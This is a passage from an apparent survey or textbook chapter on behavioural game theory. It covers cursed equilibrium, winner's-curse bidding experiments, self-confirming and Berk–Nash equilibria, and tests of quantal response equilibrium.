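The buyer correctly predicts how often owners accept each bid. Owners accept a bid of 37.5 in 37.5% of cases, so ω = σ, and a researcher who compared stated forecasts with choices, as Goeree and García-Pola did, would find no error. In experiments, people bid far too much in this game, and Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf report in *Overcoming the winner's curse* that earlier studies found people keep overbidding even after extensive feedback.

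### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin formalized this mistake in 2005 as cursed equilibrium, in which players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter χ, between 0 and 1, measures the size of the mistake. Each player best responds as if, with probability χ, the others chose each action at its average frequency regardless of what they knew, and with probability 1 − χ, they chose as they really do. At χ = 0 this is ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at χ = 1 the player is "fully cursed", like the buyer who bids 37.5.

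A partly cursed buyer maximises a weighted average of the two payoff formulas,

χ·(75 − b)·b/100 − (1 − χ)·b²/400,

which gives a bid of 150χ/(1 + 3χ). A little cursedness goes a long way here. With χ = 0.2 the buyer already bids 18.75, half of what a fully cursed buyer would bid.

The name comes from the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to overpay when an object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Avery and Kagel studied a simple case in 1997. Two bidders each see a number between 1 and 4, and the object is worth the sum of the two. They bid in a second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, a bidder who sees x bids 2x. The winner then pays twice the loser's number, which is less than the sum of the two numbers, and so always gains. A fully cursed bidder instead adds the other number's average,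 2.5, and bids x + 2.5. If both do this, a winner who saw x earns x − 2.5, and so loses money when x is below 2.5.

The estimated bidding rule for inexperienced bidders was about 1.13x + 2.64. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that Avery and Kagel could reject the Nash rule for these bidders but not the cursed rule (p = 0.21). With experience, the estimate moved to 1.34x + 1.99, which matches neither rule exactly but is still closer to the cursed one. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) reports that Eyster and Rabin's estimate of χ from these auctions has a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.67.

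In 1994, Holt and Sherman changed the range of company values and ruled out the explanation that people simply like to bid high. A cursed buyer overrates the companies that a low bid would buy, which pushes the bid up, but also doesn't notice that a higher bid buys better companies, which pushes it down. When the gap between the highest and lowest values is less than twice the lowest value, the second error has the larger effect and the cursed buyer bids too little.

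| Company's value to its owner | Rational bid | Fully cursed bid |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Bids were too high in the first case and too low in the second, both by even more than full cursedness predicts, and about right in the third. This pattern is good evidence for the theory, because a taste for high bids can't explain bids that are too low. But the stakes were tiny. In the first two cases, the rational bid earns 12.5 cents on average and the cursed bid earns 10.7, so a participant could gain less than two cents per round by thinking harder.

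In games where players have no private information to misread, cursed equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium, so it can't explain play in g2 or g3 any better.

### Knowing only the average

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, also from 2005, covers more cases. Each player sorts the situations in which others act into groups, called analogy classes, and knows only the others' average behaviour in each group. The player best replies as if the others behaved that way in every situation in the group. In equilibrium, players' beliefs about these averages are correct.

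Suppose Row plays two games equally often against Column. In both, Row can take a certain payoff of 4 or gamble on an option that pays 10 if Column plays L and nothing if Column plays R. Column always plays L in the first game and always R in the second. If Row groups the games together and forms one expectation from Column's average play, Row expects L half the time in each game, values the gamble at 5, and takes it in both. This expectation is correct on average but wrong in each game, so Row earns an average of 5 per game instead of the 7 available from gambling only in the first.

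The same idea reproduces the cursed buyer's bid. A buyer who puts all owners in one group, whatever their companies are worth, expects each of them to accept a bid of b with probability b/100, and so bids 37.5. A buyer who groups owners by whether their company is worth more or less than 50 knows that those in the upper group never accept a bid under 50. For such bids, this buyer expects a payoff of (37.5 − b)·b/100, and so bids 18.75. With ten equal groups, the bid falls to 3.75.

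The theory doesn't specify which groups people use. A researcher who picks the groups after seeing the data has much the same freedom as one who picks how level-0 players behave in a level-k model.

### Bidding against yourself

Cursed equilibrium, analogy-based expectations and level-k all explain the winner's curse as a sensible response to wrong beliefs about other people. If that is right, the curse should disappear when no other people are involved.

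Participants still overbid in the company game when Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, replaced the owner with a card, leaving no other player to misread. Most of the overbidding went away when they presented a version with only two possible values as an explicit choice between lotteries. They attributed the overbidding to difficulty with contingent reasoning, which means working out what would be true if some event, such as an accepted bid, took place.

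Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, thought Charness and Levin's experiment left a gap because it had no human opponents to compare with the card, and people may think differently when they face another person. Ivanov and colleagues used a second-price auction in which two bidders each get a whole-number signal from 0 to 10. The object is worth the higher of the two signals.

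Bidding your own signal is the only choice left after two steps of reasoning:

1. Bidding below your signal is never better than bidding your signal. The object is worth at least your signal, and your bid doesn't set the price you pay, so a low bid can only lose you a bargain.
2. Suppose, then, that nobody bids below their signal. If you bid above yours, this matters only when the other bid falls between your signal and your bid. You then win at a price at least as high as both signals, so you can't gain and may lose.

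A fully cursed bidder and a level-1 bidder with signal x both bid the average value of the object given x, which is (x² + x + 110)/22. This bid is 5 for a signal of 0, about 5.5 for a signal of 3, and 10 for a signal of 10.

In part I, participants bid against one another in eleven auctions and received each signal once, so the experimenters learned each person's complete bidding rule. In part II, with no feedback in between, they bid against a computer that copied their own part I bids. Someone who knows they overbid in part I should now realize that their opponent overbids too, and bid less. In one treatment, the screen showed participants their earlier bids. In another, nobody could bid below their signal in either part, so no sensible belief could justify overbidding even in part I.

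Ivanov and colleagues counted someone as an overbidder if at least six of their eleven bids were clearly above the signal but no higher than 10.

| Treatment | Participants | Overbidders in part I | Still overbidders in part II | Moved to their signal or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier bids on screen | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below the signal | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

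The 14 persistent overbidders in the basic treatment did not lower their bids in part II. Only 23% of those bids were best replies to their own earlier behaviour, and they each earned on average $2.81 less than they could have, compared with average earnings of $18.53 for the whole session. Overbids were almost exactly as large in the treatment that banned low bids as in the others. Nearly a third of people in the basic treatment also made bids that no belief could justify (below their signal or above 10) at least six times out of eleven.

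Ivanov and colleagues concluded that wrong beliefs probably don't cause the winner's curse, at least among beginners, but they left some possibilities open. People might follow a fixed rule of thumb in every setting, such as bidding the average value given their signal. They might miss the link between signals and bids to the same degree in every setting, even when the bids are their own. Or they might know how others bid but fail to work out what winning implies, which Ivanov and colleagues regard as a mistake in updating rather than a wrong belief.

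### Mistakes that lose nothing

*A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"* (Costa-Gomes and Shimoji, 2015) argues that this conclusion misapplies the theory and that belief-based models fit some of the data. Level-k, for instance, models beliefs about other players, but part II has no other players. Using a broader definition of overbidders, Costa-Gomes and Shimoji found clear overbidding in part II for only four of the eleven signals.

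Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, questioned the assumption that players best reply exactly. If your opponent bids their signal, you can safely bid anything from your own signal up to a million dollars, because when you win, you pay the opponent's signal and the object is worth at least that. So in equilibrium, underbidding loses money but overbidding doesn't. People who make mistakes more often when those mistakes lose them less money will therefore overbid a lot.

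The same reasoning changes the prediction for part II. Someone who bid their signal in part I now faces an opponent who does the same, so they have no reason not to bid higher. Someone who bid wildly in part I has shown that they respond weakly to payoffs, and will probably bid wildly again. We should therefore expect neither to lower their bids much.

Camerer and colleagues ran the auctions again with 46 Caltech students, using the same instructions and software, in the treatment that showed earlier bids on screen. Bids were much less extreme. Only 12 of 1,012 were above 10, whereas 27% of the comparable Ohio State students in the 2010 experiment had bid 100 or more at least once. But the overall average fell only from 6.3 to 6.2 between the two parts, and the median rose from 5.1 to 6.0. Median bids were nearly flat, around 3 to 5, for signals below 5, and then rose to slightly above the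 signal.

Researchers fitted logit models to part I, with a separate λ for each bidder, and used the estimates to predict part II. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Model, with λ varying between bidders | 2016 data (46 people) | 2010 data (108 people) |
|---|---|---|
| QRE (correct beliefs) | 1,317.6 | 3,582.0 |
| Noisy replies with cursed beliefs | 1,289.7 (χ = 0.2) | 3,549.6 (χ = 0.5) |
| Noisy replies with level-k beliefs | 1,280.9 | 3,525.8 |

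Random bidding would score 1,799.0 on the 2016 data, so noise with correct beliefs accounts for most of the improvement over random bidding, and allowing for wrong beliefs adds a small but statistically significant improvement. For 31 of the 46 people, none of the three models fitted significantly better than the other two. The predictions for part II were somewhat too high, but for 36 of the 46 people they were much more accurate than those of a model in which people reply almost perfectly to their own earlier bids.

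This supports the idea that people respond to payoffs, but it does less to support the idea that mistaken beliefs explain their bids. Overbidding costs nothing against someone who bids their signal, but the persistent overbidders in the 2010 experiment faced opponents who also overbid, and they lost money. The model can account for them only by treating their choices as very imprecise. To predict part II with cursed beliefs, Camerer and colleagues assume that χ stays the same, because someone who missed the link between other people's signals and bids wouldn't suddenly see it in a computer's. That is reasonable, but it is also one of the ways Ivanov and colleagues had said a belief-based explanation could survive their results. Once people know the computer's bidding rule, χ no longer measures a wrong forecast of what anyone will do.

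### A false belief or a way of responding?

In *Decomposing the Winner's Curse*, a 2025 working paper by Niederle, Lea Nagel and Emanuel Vespa, people again bid against computer players that copied their own past behaviour. In the literal reading of cursed equilibrium, players really believe that others act the same way whatever they know, which is hard to believe about your own bids. Cohen and Li cite the results as evidence against this reading.

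Cohen and Li propose that cursedness is a way of responding to a belief. Here is one of their examples. The state is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 sees the state, and gains from taking part in the good state and loses in the bad one. Player 2 doesn't see the state, and gets 0 by staying out or the following by entering:

| | Good state | Bad state | Average over the states |
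|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 stays out | −1 | −5 | −2 |

Player 2 correctly infers that Player 1 takes part only in the good state. Entering therefore pays 1 with probability 3/4 and −5 with probability 1/4, or −0.5 on average, so Player 2 should stay out. A cursed Player 2 also correctly expects Player 1 to be absent a quarter of the time, but she ignores the fact that this happens only in the bad state. She values entering without Player 1 at −2, the average over both states. Entering then looks worth 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25, so she enters. Any level-2 player would stay out, because level-k players draw the right conclusions from whatever they believe.

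Cohen and Li call an action like hers a cursed response. Their theory, cursed rationalizability, starts with all actions and removes those that are not a cursed response to any forecast of the others' play. It then repeats this step, allowing only forecasts that use the remaining actions. Players' forecasts don't have to be correct. This avoids an awkward assumption of cursed equilibrium, that players have enough experience to know how often others take each action but haven't noticed that they keep losing money.

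Dropping the assumption of correct beliefs changes the theory's predictions little in the standard experiments. If buyers start by treating every response from the owner as possible, the theory still predicts a bid of 37.5 for the company, and x + 2.5 in Avery and Kagel's auctions. It can also explain how people bid against their own earlier strategies. A fully cursed bidder in a second-price auction treats the object as having a fixed value that depends only on their own signal, and bids that value whatever the opponent does. Such a bidder should therefore bid the same in both parts of the 2010 experiment, as the persistent overbidders roughly did. The rule of thumb that Ivanov and colleagues mentioned predicts the same behavior, so these auctions can't distinguish the two explanations.

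Betting games give the theory some independent support. In the one that Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer ran, Player 2 often bet in the two middle states, although careful reasoning rules it out. Given only what Player 2 knew there, betting paid 3 more on average than refusing, so a fully cursed player would bet too. In a similar game that Søvik published in 2009, Cohen and Li find that people bet less often in the positions where the theory guarantees a bet only at a higher χ.

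Other evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in imagining events. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), also by Cohen and Li, examines three experiments that changed how a game was presented, for instance by letting people move one after another instead of at the same time. Neither Nash equilibrium nor cursed equilibrium predicts any effect, but behaviour changed substantially. People drew better conclusions from events they had seen than from events they had to imagine. Moser, who ran one of the three experiments, attributes a substantial part of the winner's curse to mistakes in hypothetical thinking, and considers models of such thinking more promising than cursed equilibrium or level-k.

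Cursed rationalizability doesn't capture that effect either, as Cohen and Li acknowledge. It also doesn't explain the behavior of the people who overbid in Charness and Levin's experiment, where they bid against a card and had no other player's choice to misread.

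## Does experience make beliefs correct?

Buyers who overbid for the company in Samuelson and Bazerman's game keep overbidding even after plenty of feedback. This is a problem for the main defence of assuming correct beliefs, which is that people with wrong beliefs will be surprised, learn from it and end up right. The defence works only if wrong beliefs lead to surprises and people respond to a surprise by considering the correct explanation, and either condition can fail.

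### Errors that never meet any evidence

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves.

| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accepts | 3 | 1 |

If the entrant enters, the incumbent does better by accepting. An entrant who knows this will enter and earn 3. But an entrant who thinks the chance of acceptance is below two thirds expects less than 2 from entering, so it stays out. The incumbent then never has to respond, so the entrant never learns that the belief was wrong.

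This error can last in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players best reply to their beliefs and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the game is played (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*).

Staying out is also a Nash equilibrium outcome here, because planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if nobody ever enters. With three players, self-confirming equilibrium can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose player 1 chooses to continue or stop. If player 1 continues, player 2 then chooses between the same two options. If both continue, everybody gets 1. If either stops, player 3 picks L or R without knowing who stopped. L gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and the others 0, and R gives player 2 a payoff of 3 and the others 0.

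Suppose player 1 expects player 3 to pick R, and player 2 expects L. Each expects a payoff of zero from stopping, so both continue. Player 3 then never gets to choose, so this can go on indefinitely even though at least one of them is wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 must agree on the probability p that player 3 picks L. Player 1 continues only if 3p is at most 1, and player 2 only if 3(1 − p) is at most 1. They can't both continue in a Nash equilibrium, because p would have to be at most 1/3 and at least 2/3.

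Some false beliefs of this kind disappear if players think about one another's payoffs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops this refinement. An entrant who knows that the incumbent gets 1 from accepting and 0 from fighting can work out that the incumbent will accept. Players 1 and 2 can't predict player 3's choice this way, because player 3 gets nothing either way.

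Players can also experiment. Suppose the entrant thinks there is a 20% chance that incumbents always accept and an 80% chance that they always fight. Entering once gives an average payoff of 0.6, 1.4 less than staying out. If the incumbent accepts, the entrant gains 1 in every later round, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than seven rounds remain after it. Players who care enough about the future will therefore correct some of their errors. But Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, note that false beliefs about situations two or more steps away from normal play can survive no matter how patient the players are.

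They also give an example of a false belief that corrects itself. A peasant can eat some seed corn, worth 1, or plant it and grow 4. The dictator has promised to take 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war comes half the time. The peasant expects 1.5 from planting, and plants. An economist notices that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes 1, and advises the dictator to always set high taxes. The peasant stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and everyone can see that the advice was bad. If the dictator had wrongly believed that a good policy would fail, nobody would have tried it, and the error would have lasted.

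Battigalli (2026) points out in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria* that learning leads to Nash equilibrium when players observe enough, and only to self-confirming equilibrium when they don't. According to *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same if everyone moves at once and then sees all the choices and any chance events. A lack of evidence therefore can't explain why people overestimated R in g2.

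### Fitting the wrong model

People can also see plenty of evidence and misinterpret it. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium for this case in 2016. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, describe it as an equilibrium in which people use data to choose the best-fitting model from a set of wrong models.

In Ochs's game, Row does better with Heads if Column plays Heads more than 20% of the time. Suppose Row is certain that Column players play Heads either 50% or 10% of the time, but doesn't know which. Column plays Heads in 25 of the first 100 rounds. That record is about 47 times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 50%, so Row settles on 10% and plays Tails. But the true rate is 25%, at which Heads earns Row 1.00 on average and Tails 0.75. More data at that rate would make Row more confident in the mistaken 10% estimate.

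Column's behaviour responds to Row's, however. If Row always plays Tails, Column does best with Heads, and then the coin-toss model fits better and Row switches to Heads. Play can settle only where both models fit equally well. If p is Column's frequency of Heads, this requires

p·ln(0.5/0.1) = (1 − p)·ln(0.9/0.5),

which gives p = 26.8%. Row can't tell the two models apart at that rate. If Row gives the coin-toss model a probability of one quarter, the two average out to a belief of 20%, and Row is indifferent between Heads and Tails. Column has correct beliefs and is indifferent when Row plays Heads half the time. This is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. Row believes 20%, the truth is 26.8%, and Heads really pays 1.07 to Tails's 0.73.

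Row sees every choice that Column makes, so self-confirming equilibrium would not allow this error. A suspicious Row would notice that about 27 Heads in 100 fits neither model well. Berk–Nash players never notice this, because they only compare their models with one another. Jehiel's players, who assume that an opponent behaves the same way in two different games, make a similar error.

Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober show that, contrary to the evolutionary defence of Nash equilibrium, people with wrong models don't always earn less and die out in games. In their theory, groups with higher payoffs grow, and players can recognise which group an opponent belongs to. A group with a wrong model can then do better than a group with a correct one, because opponents adjust to its behaviour, much as careful drivers give way to a reckless one. A wrong model may also do badly while it is rare and well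 once it is common, because the data its holders collect depend on whom they play.

### Players who doubt all their models

Players in a Berk–Nash equilibrium never suspect that the true model is missing from the ones they consider. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), studies players who do suspect this and who prefer options that still do reasonably well if their models are somewhat wrong.

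A simple version of this caution changes the prediction for Ochs's game. Suppose Row correctly believes that Column plays Heads 20% of the time, but fears being wrong by up to five percentage points and judges each option by its worst case. Heads is then worth 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 and Tails 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Row now prefers Tails at the Nash frequencies, so they are no longer an equilibrium. Row is indifferent only when Column plays Heads 23% of the time. Column's two options are mirror images, so a Column player with the same caution is still indifferent when Row plays Heads half the time.

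This illustrates one of Formenti's main results, that a Nash equilibrium in which players randomize need not be self-confirming once they distrust their models. More informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes that can last. If players also see their own payoffs, and worry only about models that fit what they have observed, the version of self-confirming equilibrium with correct reference beliefs becomes Nash equilibrium.

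The theories in this and earlier sections therefore differ in what players have to observe.

| Theory | What players must learn | Errors that can last |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium and QRE | What others do, including in situations that a player's own choices prevent | None |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | What others do in situations that arise | What others would do elsewhere |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | Which of their own models fits best | Anything that none of the models allows for |
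| Analogy-based equilibrium | Average behaviour in each group of situations | Differences within a group |
| Cursed equilibrium | How often others take each action | How actions depend on private information |
| M and S equilibrium | Enough to rank the options, or to find the best one | Any error that leaves that answer unchanged |

### Sixty rounds of stated beliefs

For *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had New York University students play this game 60 times.

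| | Player 2: Green | Player 2: Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1: Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose Red 60% of the time. The experiment put 112 students in four groups. In two groups, students kept the same opponent throughout, and in the other two, they met a random opponent each round. In one group of each kind, students also forecast their opponent's choice before every round and could earn up to ten cents per forecast.

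Researchers who model learning usually can't observe beliefs, so they assume a formula for them. In fictitious play, a player's belief is the average of all the opponent's past choices. Under another common formula, players expect the opponent to repeat the last choice. Nyarko and Schotter could check these formulas against the beliefs the students stated.

The students' forecasts never settled down, whereas a running average does so after a few rounds. Among students with a fixed opponent, the stated probability of Red changed by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 would differ by 33 on average. The stated probability also differed from the running average by about 25 points, and this gap was as large in the last twenty rounds as in the first twenty.

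The next table shows how often choices were best replies to each kind of belief. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Belief | Same opponent | Random opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the player | 76% | 79% |
| Average of past choices | 55% | 67% |
| Last choice | 56% | 60% |

People mostly acted on the beliefs they reported. Nyarko and Schotter conclude that random matching made little difference. But it did bring choices closer to the running average, which is a more sensible forecast for a stranger than for a familiar opponent who may be trying to outguess you.

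The forecasts were not very good. Over 60 rounds, a student who always answered fifty-fifty would have earned $4.50 from forecasting.

| Forecast | Earnings: same opponent | Earnings: random opponents | Average probability given to the actual choice: same opponent | Random opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the player | $4.26 | $4.16 | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| Average of past choices | $4.43 | $4.47 | 51.3% | 52.5% |
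| Always fifty-fifty | $4.50 | $4.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The last two columns show that the students' hunches contained some information, slightly more than the running averages did. The students earned less than they would have by always answering fifty-fifty because they trusted their hunches too much. The payment rule has heavy penalties for confident errors, but someone whose 80% forecasts came true 80% of the time could not have done worse than fifty-fifty on average. The students were still overconfident after 60 rounds with feedback.

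Yet the average choices came fairly close to equilibrium. By the end, the share of Red in the four groups was between 52% and 66%, depending on the player's role. Average play can therefore look like a Nash equilibrium even when few players hold equilibrium beliefs. As in other experiments, though, some students may have adjusted their forecasts to match their choices, which would make the 76% and 79% too high.

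Asking the students for forecasts had little effect on their choices. It did affect choices in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, but only among players whose own possible payoffs were very unequal, and no player in this game has such payoffs.

### Predicting when cooperation will end

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2024), Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel studied a harder learning problem, in which the right forecast depends on what has happened so far. About 300 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with these payoffs.

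| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 51, 51 | 22, 63 |
| **You defect** | 63, 22 | 39, 39 |

In half the sessions, each game lasted exactly eight rounds. In the others, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. Participants faced a new opponent in each game. They played the first four games without any mention of beliefs. From the fifth game on, they also stated the probability that the other player would cooperate in each round. Most sessions had time for nine to thirteen games.

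In the last few games, people's average forecasts for the first eight rounds were within one percentage point of the true cooperation rate in the fixed-length games and within two points in the others. People also looked ahead. When both players had cooperated for seven rounds, they put the chance of cooperation in round eight below 60% if the game was about to end and above 95% if it might continue. A player who expected past behavior to continue would have said nearly 100% in both cases.

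Most of the larger errors shrank as people played more games, but two did not. People overestimated cooperation by 9.5 points in round seven of the fixed-length games and underestimated it by 11 points in round one of the games of uncertain length. Beliefs moved in the right direction in both cases, but opponents' behaviour was changing too, and beliefs didn't catch up.

Forecasts were least accurate in situations people seldom met. In the games of uncertain length, Aoyagi and colleagues checked whether each forecast fell in the correct third of the scale. In round two, 80% of forecasts did, but only 29% did when the player had cooperated in round one and the opponent had defected.

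They also used a statistical model to infer which strategies people played and which they expected from others. Participants who played Grim (cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever) seemed to believe that 80% of the others played Grim too. The actual share was an estimated 18%, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, was twice as common. Two players who both cooperate throughout can't tell whether the other is playing Grim or tit-for-tat, so they see nothing that would correct this belief. An entrant who stays out also sees nothing that would correct a wrong belief. In the games of uncertain length, beliefs about strategies barely became more accurate with experience.

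In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) did find that such beliefs became more accurate. Their participants had more practice and chose whole strategies instead of single moves, and either could explain the difference.

Most people chose strategies that were best, or nearly best, given what they seemed to believe. The exceptions were those who always defected in the fixed-length games (12%) and those who always cooperated in the others (11%). This explains why cooperation lasted so long in the fixed-length games. The most common plan was to start defecting in round seven. If the opponent never forgives a defection, starting in round six instead changes the total payoff from the last three rounds as follows:

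| Opponent would first defect in | You defect from round 6 | You defect from round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 7 | 63 + 39 + 39 = 141 | 51 + 39 + 39 = 129 |
| Round 8, or never | 63 + 39 + 39 = 141 | 51 + 63 + 39 = 153 |

Starting in round six instead of round seven gains 12 against an opponent who would start in round seven and loses 12 against one who would wait longer, so it is better on average only if more than half of opponents would start in round seven. People who planned to start in round seven believed that 43% of others would do the same and that the rest would wait longer, so waiting made sense given those beliefs. Against the strategies people actually used, starting in round six was slightly better.

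The mistake was small, and people had little reason to correct it because the common plan earned 97% of the best available payoff. They were still learning when the sessions ended. On average, they expected 49% of opponents to start defecting in round eight in the early games, but only 29% in the late games. The share they expected to start in round seven rose from 6% to 30%. Their own choices also shifted toward earlier defection.

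## Can a theory that frees beliefs still be refuted?

The easiest way to explain a surprising choice is to assume that the person expected something odd. If researchers see only choices and can assume any beliefs, it isn't obvious what could prove them wrong.

### Choices that no belief explains

Suppose people always choose the best reply to their own belief, whatever that belief is. This theory rules out only options that are best against no belief. In the game g1, the option Y comes very close to being one. These are the chooser's payoffs again:

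| Own choice | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 240 |
| Y | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Suppose a player expects B with probability b and Y with probability y. Y pays at least as much as R only if b is at most 11 times y, and at least as much as B only if b is at least 12 times y. Both hold only if b and y are zero, so Y is a best reply only for someone certain that the other player will choose R, in which case all three options pay 10. Yet 22% of choices were Y, and the average participant gave R a probability of only 13%. The theory that players choose best replies to their beliefs therefore fails in g1, even when it allows them any beliefs.

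In g2, R is in the same position. It pays as much as B only for a player who is certain that the other will choose R, and it pays less under any other belief. Only 6% of choices in g2 were R, so the theory comes much closer to fitting. In g3 the theory rules out no option, because each one is the best reply to some range of beliefs.

Assuming that people always choose best replies is too strict, since Friedman and Ward found noise in both beliefs and choices. A looser theory lets each person have their own belief and their own noisy way of choosing, which only has to make better-paying options more likely. In g1 nobody can then choose Y more than half the time, because some other option always pays at least as much. Every outcome in which Y's share is below one half remains possible, and these make up three quarters of all outcomes. In g2 the only restriction is that R can't be more common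 than B, and in g3 there is still no restriction. Allowing noise in both beliefs and choices makes the theory more realistic, but it then rules out very little in a single game.

### Beliefs restricted by reasoning

A theory can restrict beliefs without requiring them to be correct. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, assume that everyone chooses the best option after a private disturbance to their payoffs. They also assume that everyone knows how these disturbances are distributed, and knows that the others know this and choose in the same way.

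In one of their examples, Row and Column each choose Heads or Tails. Row earns 1 if the choices match, and Column earns 1 if they don't. Each option's payoff also gets its own random disturbance, drawn uniformly from between −2 and 2. Even if Row is certain that Column will play Tails, Row plays Heads whenever the disturbances favour Heads by more than 1, which happens 28% of the time. The same holds for every option of either player, so neither can reasonably expect the other to play an option less than 28% of the time. With beliefs limited in this way, every option must be played at least 40% of the time. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the minimum to 45%, then 48%, and in the limit 50%. Only the QRE survives, without any assumption that beliefs are correct.

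In the other example, Row's prize for matching on Heads is 9, and the noise is logit with λ = 5. Someone who is certain of the other's choice now makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, so the first round of reasoning rules out almost nothing. Later rounds don't help, and the lower limits all stay below 1%.

Every QRE survives this procedure in any game. How much else survives depends on the payoffs and on the noise, which the researcher has to know in advance.

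### Correct beliefs and unrestricted noise

If the researcher doesn't know the distribution of the noise, even a theory with correct beliefs can fit anything, as Haile and colleagues proved for quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Goeree and Louis give an example in which one person chooses between $0 and $1, and only the payoff from the $0 option has a random disturbance. The disturbance is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, so it averages zero. A person who maximises the disturbed payoff takes the $0 option whenever the disturbance is +2. If p is 90%, the disturbance is −18 the other 10% of the time, and the person turns down the dollar 90% of the time.

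Haile and colleagues show that noise can make a player usually choose $0 over $1 even when both options must have the same kind of noise. Suppose the noise added to the $1 option is a number drawn evenly from between −6 and 6. The noise added to the $0 option is the same number plus 1.2, minus 12 if the result is above 6. Each option's noise is then spread evenly between −6 and 6. But 90% of the time the $0 option's noise is 1.2 higher, which outweighs the dollar, so the player chooses $0.

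This carries over to games because a player with correct beliefs compares fixed expected payoffs. We can calculate those payoffs from how often the others choose each option, then pick disturbances that produce whatever choices we saw. We could do this for g2, where 88% of people chose B, and the result would count as a QRE.

Haile and colleagues object to the habit of treating a good fit in one game as evidence for QRE, but they say their argument is no criticism of QRE itself. They show that even the logit rule can be a weak test. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, with three options for each player, logit QRE gives one option a probability near zero for all but small values of λ. A researcher can then adjust λ to match almost any split between the other two, provided that players choose the equilibrium option at least as often as its rival.

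### Restoring the ranking

The proof doesn't apply to regular QRE, which requires people to choose better-paying options more often. One way to guarantee this is to assume that any set of disturbances would be equally likely if swapped between the options. Every case in which the disturbances favour the $0 option by more than a dollar then has an equally likely counterpart in which they favour the $1 option by as much. People also choose the $1 option whenever the disturbances differ by less than a dollar, so they must choose it more than half the time. In both constructions above, swapping the disturbances would greatly change how likely they are.

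Goeree and Louis conclude that this assumption makes the critique "vacuous". That seems too strong, because the critique was that QRE needs such an assumption to have any content, and Haile and colleagues themselves list regular QRE among the promising ways to test QRE. The assumption can also be false, for instance if people prefer the option at the top of the screen or if the noise is larger for options with larger payoffs.

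The ranking also limits how many outcomes M equilibrium allows. A player with K options can rank them by popularity in K! ways (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), and each ranking takes up an equal share of that player's possible choice frequencies. In any one M equilibrium, the payoffs fix one ranking for every player, so the choice set can cover at most 1 divided by the product of the players' K! values. All the choice sets together can cover at most 1 divided by the largest K!, because the player with the most options has only one ranking for any given choices by the others.

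| Players | Options each | Largest possible choice set | All choice sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 4.2% |

These limits hold for almost all payoffs, except when options tie exactly. They also apply to regular QRE, since nearly every choice that M equilibrium allows is a regular QRE. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues use the same idea to answer the worry that QRE can't be refuted, by making the ranking itself the theory.

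The limits are weaker in symmetric games, where researchers usually assume that one set of choice frequencies describes both players. The share covered can then be much larger. In g9, one of Goeree and García-Pola's two-player games, the symmetric regular QREs cover two thirds of the possible outcomes.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, M equilibrium requires both players to defect more than half the time, which excludes three quarters of the possible outcomes, but it allows players to hold any beliefs.

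### Scoring theories by how much they allow

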